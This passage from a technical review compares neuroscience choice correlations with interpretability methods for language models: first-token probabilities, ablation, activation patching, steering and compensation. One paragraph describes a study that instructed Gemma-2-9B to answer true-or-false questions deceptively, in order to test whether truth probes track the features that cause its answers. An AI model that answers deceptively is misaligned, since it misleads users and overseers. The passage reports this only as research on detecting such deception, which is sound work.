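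When answers can be several tokens long, the probability of writing "1" includes the cases where the model goes on to write "17", so Ansari multiplies the probability of writing each number by the probability that the model stops there.

The first token may also be unrelated to the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. A model may begin with a phrase such as "I believe", or with "A" as an ordinary word before choosing option C.

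The usual calculation rescales the probabilities of the allowed answers to add up to 1, which can hide the fact that the model was very unlikely to give any of them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, choosing from five numbers. Qwen3-4B almost always began by answering the quoted question. In one set of 120 prompts, the five numbers typically had a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but their rescaled probabilities still looked like a forecast.

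Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts separated correct from incorrect readers no better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.49. When the experimenters began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the area rose to 0.62. Reporting the total probability of the permitted answers would have revealed the problem, even without knowing which readers were right. This total isn't a complete test, because in another task "True" and "False" together had almost no probability, but their relative probabilities still predicted whether a trivia answer was correct, with an area of 0.86.

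### Answers that follow reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, its first token usually contains no information about the choice. Ansari found that Qwen3-0.6B, in its default setting, assigned a probability of 0.99965 to starting with the marker that opens its reasoning. The experimenter can instead measure the gap between the options at the decision token, but the reasoning text may already have settled the choice by then. According to *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026), answer tokens can have high probabilities at this point whether the reasoning was good or bad.

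The probability of the final answer often changes well before the reasoning ends. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured this probability throughout gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on mathematics problems and found that it was mostly close to either its starting level or its final level. Across datasets, one Gemma 4 model often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. To get a graded gap from Gemini Flash 3, Kumaran and colleagues cut the reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for an answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning, but the best place to cut probably varies between models.

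Each gap also applies to only one sampled text. To find the choice rate for the prompt, the experimenter still has to generate many texts, but can average the answer probabilities at the end of each text instead of counting answers. In the earlier example of a model that begins with "Usually" or "Rarely", averaging probabilities takes about a fifth as many texts as counting answers to reach the same precision. If the reasoning always fully determines the answer, the probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, and averaging them takes almost as many texts as counting.

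### Overconfidence after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can make its probabilities much more extreme. Ansari compared 15 models before and after this training and found that, when asked for a random number, every model spread its probability less evenly afterwards. For gemma-3-4b choosing between 1 and 30, the share of probability that would have to move to make all numbers equally likely rose from 0.135 to 0.966. When the reply began with "Answer: ", the tuned model gave 17 a probability of 1.000 to three decimal places, although nothing in the request favoured 17.

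Extreme probabilities need not reflect large differences in quality. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made models begin their solutions to mathematics problems with different first tokens. Before fine-tuning, Gemma4-31B was right 70% of the time with its most likely first token and 55% with its twentieth most likely. After fine-tuning, it gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, but was about as accurate when it started with the others. The probabilities correctly describe what the model would write, but they are a poor guide to how much the first token affects accuracy.

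This makes the slope of a psychometric curve hard to compare between models. If fine-tuning multiplied every logit gap by five, the network's threshold would fall to a fifth, but the order of the stimuli and the point where both answers are equally likely would stay the same. Gaps can differ between models by much more than a factor of five. In a number-comparison task in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), the average gap was about 8 for a version of Llama 3 8B and about 0.005 for a Phi model.

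Kumaran and colleagues corrected for scale by dividing the gaps in each task by a single temperature, fitted so that the resulting probabilities matched the model's accuracy. The correction worked well on new images in the simple visual tasks. It doesn't affect CC, because dividing all the gaps by the same positive number doesn't change their correlation with a unit.

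## Checking the correlation by changing the unit

A unit can correlate with a choice because it affects the choice or because both depend on something else. In an artificial network, an experimenter can tell these cases apart by changing the unit's activation partway through a forward pass and recalculating the decision variable, d. The result is exact, so one pass with the change and one without it are enough.

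### Zeroing, nudging and replacing

The most common change is to set the unit's activation, rᵢ, to zero, which researchers call ablation. With a linear readout, this lowers d by wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ is the unit's readout weight.

A nudge adds a small amount δ to the activation, which changes d by wᵢδ. In a deep network, the change in d divided by δ is the gradient of d with respect to the unit. Standard software calculates this gradient for every unit in one backward pass, whereas zeroing 4,096 units one at a time takes 4,096 forward passes.

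Activation patching replaces a unit's activation rᵢ with rᵢ′, its activation when the network runs on another input. This changes d by wᵢ(rᵢ′ − rᵢ). A variant uses the unit's average activation over many inputs.

The three-unit network has activations of 1, 2 and 1 and readout weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. The table shows how much d changes under each intervention and which noise source gives choice correlations (CCs) in the same proportions. The replacement values come from an input with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 6.

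| Change to one unit at a time | Size of change in d for units 1, 2, 3 | Matching noise | CC of units 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1, 1, 0 | Dropout | 0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| Add 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05, 0 | Equal Gaussian noise | 0.89, 0.45, 0 |
| Replace with the other input's value | 1, 2, 0 | Independent noise with SDs of 1, 4 and 1 | 0.45, 0.89, 0 |
| None | – | Equal noise on the inputs | 0.89, 0.45, 0.89 |

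Dropout matches zeroing because it sets units to zero at random. Gaussian noise matches nudging because it nudges units at random. Replacement moves the first unit by 1 and the second by 4, so it matches noise with those standard deviations. Input noise matches none of the three because it also gives the unread copy a high CC.

An experimenter should therefore compare each correlation with the matching intervention. Gradients and CCs under dropout give different results for the first two units, although both measurements are correct. Even with the matching intervention, only the sizes of the effects match, and their signs can differ. If a unit has a positive weight and a negative activation, zeroing it raises d, but its CC under dropout is still positive.

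### Redundant units

These matches can fail when the readout is nonlinear. Suppose two units each have an activation of 1 and a later layer passes on only the larger value, so d = max(r₁, r₂). Zeroing either unit leaves d at 1, while zeroing both lowers it to 0. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 sometimes removes both units and gives each a CC of 0.58. An experimenter who zeroed the units one at a time would wrongly dismiss these correlations. Zeroing every pair would reveal the dependence, but a layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs.

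Removing several units can have a small average effect even if the units are not redundant. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed sparse autoencoder features that responded to particular names in GPT-2. Removing the five most selective features lowered the average logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 3.71 to 3.47. But removing a single feature lowered the difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where that feature's name was the answer and had almost no effect on the others, so the average over all prompts understates each feature's importance. Even a drop of 0.67 leaves most of the difference, which suggests that other parts of the network also carry information about the name.

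### Compensation

Removing one component can also change the activity of others in ways that partly restore the answer. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) zeroed ten attention heads in GPT-2 XL and found that changes elsewhere restored 0.97 logits of the answer's lead. Backup components supplied 0.51 of this, and the rest came from weaker suppression by other heads and from the network's final normalisation step.

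A network can compensate for the loss of a unit without reacting to the damage. Suppose r₂ = −0.4r₁ and d = r₁ + r₂. When r₁ is 1, zeroing it lowers d by 0.6 rather than 1, because r₂ rises from −0.4 to 0. This arrangement can also give a unit a correlation with the opposite sign to its effect on d. Noise on r₁ gives the second unit a CC of −1, but increasing r₂ directly raises d.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found this kind of opposition in four language models that judged whether statements were true. One or two neurons accounted for just over half of each model's preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the strength of the signal in these neurons and measured the effect on 81 neurons and directions downstream. For 68 of them, the contribution to the answer changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those opposed it.

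The opposition was already present in the undamaged models, so compensation can occur without any component becoming active in response to the damage. But the study covered only one task and only directions whose output weights promoted or suppressed words such as "true". The proportion of opposing directions may differ for other tasks or other directions, and some components may still become active only after damage.

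### When silencing a brain area has no effect

Neuroscientists have often found choice-related activity in brain areas that an animal apparently does not need for the choice. Zaidel and colleagues note that neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) and the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), both in parietal cortex, have high choice probabilities (CPs). Yet some experiments found that silencing LIP did not affect judgements of motion and silencing VIP did not affect judgements of heading.

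Silencing LIP does affect other behaviour. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* reports that silencing it made monkeys choose targets on the opposite side less often when they were free to choose either. Compensation may also hide some effects on judgements. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* reports that animals compensated on two time scales for the deficits caused by silencing this region, so the result can depend on when they are tested.

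Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues analysed conflicting results from correlation and inactivation in monkeys judging their heading. Individual neurons in VIP and MSTd were about equally sensitive to heading, but those in VIP had higher CCs. Silencing MSTd impaired the monkeys' judgements, while silencing VIP did not. In the vestibular task, CCs in MSTd were about 1.1 times the values expected from the best readout, which is consistent with a ratio of 1. The ratio in VIP was about 2.4.

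To explain the conflict, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues modelled the monkey's estimate of its heading as a weighted average of one estimate from each area. If the weights are a_M for MSTd and a_V for VIP, and they add up to 1, the variance of the combined estimate is

variance = a_M²ε_M + a_V²ε_V + 2a_M a_V ε_MV

Here ε_M and ε_V are the variances of the two areas' estimates, and ε_MV is their covariance. The monkey's threshold is the square root of the total. Silencing one area gives the other a weight of 1.

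Two versions of the model fitted the data, one with independent noise in each area and one with some noise shared between areas. The thresholds below come from putting the study's typical parameter values into the formula.

| Noise in the two areas | Weights on MSTd, VIP | CC relative to best weighting, MSTd, VIP | Threshold, both active | VIP silenced | MSTd silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.44, 1.4 | 4.1° | 3.9° | 6.7° |
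| Partly shared | 0.93, 0.07 | 1.1, 2.4 | 2.4° | 2.2° | 6.2° |

Silencing VIP barely changes the threshold in either version, but for different reasons. With independent noise, the monkey gives VIP too much weight, so silencing the area removes about as much harmful noise as useful information. With shared noise, VIP has little influence on the decision, and its high CCs come mostly from fluctuations it shares with MSTd, as in the unread neurons simulated by Gu and colleagues.

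Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues favour the version with shared noise. The other version implies that the brain uses less than 1% of the information in a population of 1,000 neurons. It also predicts that partly silencing VIP would improve the monkey's judgements, which experimenters can test.

Measuring CP before and after inactivation is another way to separate its sources. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* did this in four monkeys, using local field potentials (voltage signals from the tissue around an electrode). Any CP that remains after the local neurons stop firing can't come from their effect on the choice.

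When an experimenter zeroes some units in an artificial network, the remaining weights do not adjust. If the version with independent noise were such a network, zeroing VIP would remove 56% of d's response to heading, even though MSTd alone could distinguish the headings just as well. To compare the result with brain inactivation, an experimenter should therefore measure both how far d's average moves and how well d separates the stimuli.

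### Correlation and intervention in language models

Several recent studies have ranked the same units or directions by both kinds of measure. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked 16,384 sparse autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with a linear probe that detects truth from the model's activations, and again by the gradient of the difference between the "true" and "false" logits. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, and the overall rank correlation was 0.10.

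They then removed features and counted how often the answer changed. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing 16 features that ranked highly only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The features on both lists were chosen partly by their gradients, so their larger effect is not surprising. A more informative comparison used no gradients. Taking activations into account as well as alignment with the probe raised the share of changed answers from 6.1% to 17.6%. This fits the formula for zeroing, in which the effect depends on a unit's activation as well as its weight.

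*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of neurons in five language models that had to copy a website's name or address from the prompt. One ranked neurons by how much zeroing each one reduced the probability of the right answer, and the other by how well each neuron's activation distinguished these prompts from unrelated arithmetic questions. The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one model. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons carry overlapping signals, which could easily change which one comes first. The second ranking also measures tuning to the type of prompt, so it could differ from the zeroing results even if the neurons' signals didn't overlap.

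The best direction for detecting a concept also tends to differ from the best one for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions in three models. The range ran from Δμ, the difference between the average activations for two classes of text, to a version of Σ⁻¹Δμ, which gives less weight to directions that vary a lot within each class. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best one for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally, so a direction could not do better just by changing the model more.

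The earlier example of two units with correlated noise shows why the directions differ. The best readout gave the second unit zero weight, but moving the activations from one stimulus to the other requires changing both units.

### How far to move the activations

The effect of a nudge depends on its size, which is easy to misjudge when comparing models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested parallels between language models and brains in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In one common procedure, an experimenter multiplies a concept's direction by a fixed number, adds it at a fixed relative depth, and measures the probability of a related first token. With this procedure, steering appeared to become steadily more effective as Qwen3 models increased from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

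The size of the activations and the length of the direction both varied between models, so the same setting moved the activations by 12% to 27% of their size. This share did not rise steadily with model size. Correcting the unscaled nudges, the first-token measure, or the fixed layer and strength alone was enough to remove the apparent trend.

Wu and colleagues then scaled each nudge to the size of the activations and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts. Steering worked in every model, but its effect no longer rose significantly with model size. The estimated increase was 0.31 per doubling of parameter count (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate rise is still possible.

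The audit also found that the choice of ranking can change the result of zeroing neurons. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by gradient times activation, which approximates the effect of zeroing them, zeroing the top neurons for Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but zeroing those for English selectively harmed English in only five. When they ranked neurons by how much more active they were for one language, each language showed a selective effect in seven of nine models.

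### Activations that no input produces

An intervention can also mislead by creating a combination of activations that never occurs in use. In the three-unit network, r₁ and r₃ are equal for every input, so changing either one alone creates a combination that no input can produce. Suppose the network has another unit that computes max(0, r₁ − r₃), with a readout weight of −5. This unit is zero for every input, but adding 0.1 to r₁ activates it, and d falls by 0.4. Raising the input x₁ by 0.1 raises d by 0.1, so even a small change to r₁ alone can give an effect with the wrong sign.

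*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a similar case. Grant, Han and colleagues changed a small network's decision as expected by adding the average difference in activations between two classes, but on one input this worked only by activating a unit that was silent on all natural inputs. They also found that three common kinds of intervention moved activations outside their natural range in real networks. Such a shift is harmless if later layers do not respond to it, but whether they respond can depend on the input. To help researchers detect the harmful cases, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides a benchmark that adds pathways to a real model without changing its behaviour on the test prompts.

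Zero may be an unusual value for a unit. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 for a true statement and 1 for a false one. The neutral value is the midpoint, 2, so setting the unit to zero pushes it past its usual value for a false statement. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs is generally safer, but Ahmad and colleagues found that this could also move a unit far outside the range of its activations for a particular pair of statements. In the most extreme case, the average was about five times as far from the neutral value as the two activations were.

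The choice of intervention matters less in some experiments on groups of neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared zeroing groups with replacing their activations by averages, and the drops in accuracy from the two methods had correlations between 0.80 and 0.98. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reached the same main conclusion with zeros, averages and values from another input. Agreement between methods is reassuring, but they could all create the same effect by separating units that normally vary together.

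### Why covariation is still worth measuring

Covariation shows which units differ between runs that end in different choices. Changing a unit with a large readout weight but a constant activation would strongly affect the network's choice, yet that unit explains none of the variation in choices. Changing the unread copy would have no effect on the choice, even though its activation can help predict it.

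Units that matter for an answer are not always good predictors. Kadir and colleagues tried to detect prompts that asked for network information by using the neuron in each model that had the largest effect when zeroed. In Qwen3.5-9B, the area under the ROC curve was 1.000 on data from the original source but fell to 0.285 on data from another source. It fell below 0.5 in three of the five models.

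Covariation describes normal operation only if the variation also occurs in use. Examples are differences between inputs, sampled text, and noise that was present during training and remains on. Dropout or Gaussian noise added only at test time can separate r₁ from r₃, as an intervention does.

An experimenter can reduce this problem by replacing the values of units that normally vary together all at once. Setting both r₁ and r₃ to their values for an input with x₁ = 2 leaves the extra unit silent and raises d by 1, as the input itself would. But this can't show which of the two units the decision depends on, because that requires changing one without the other.
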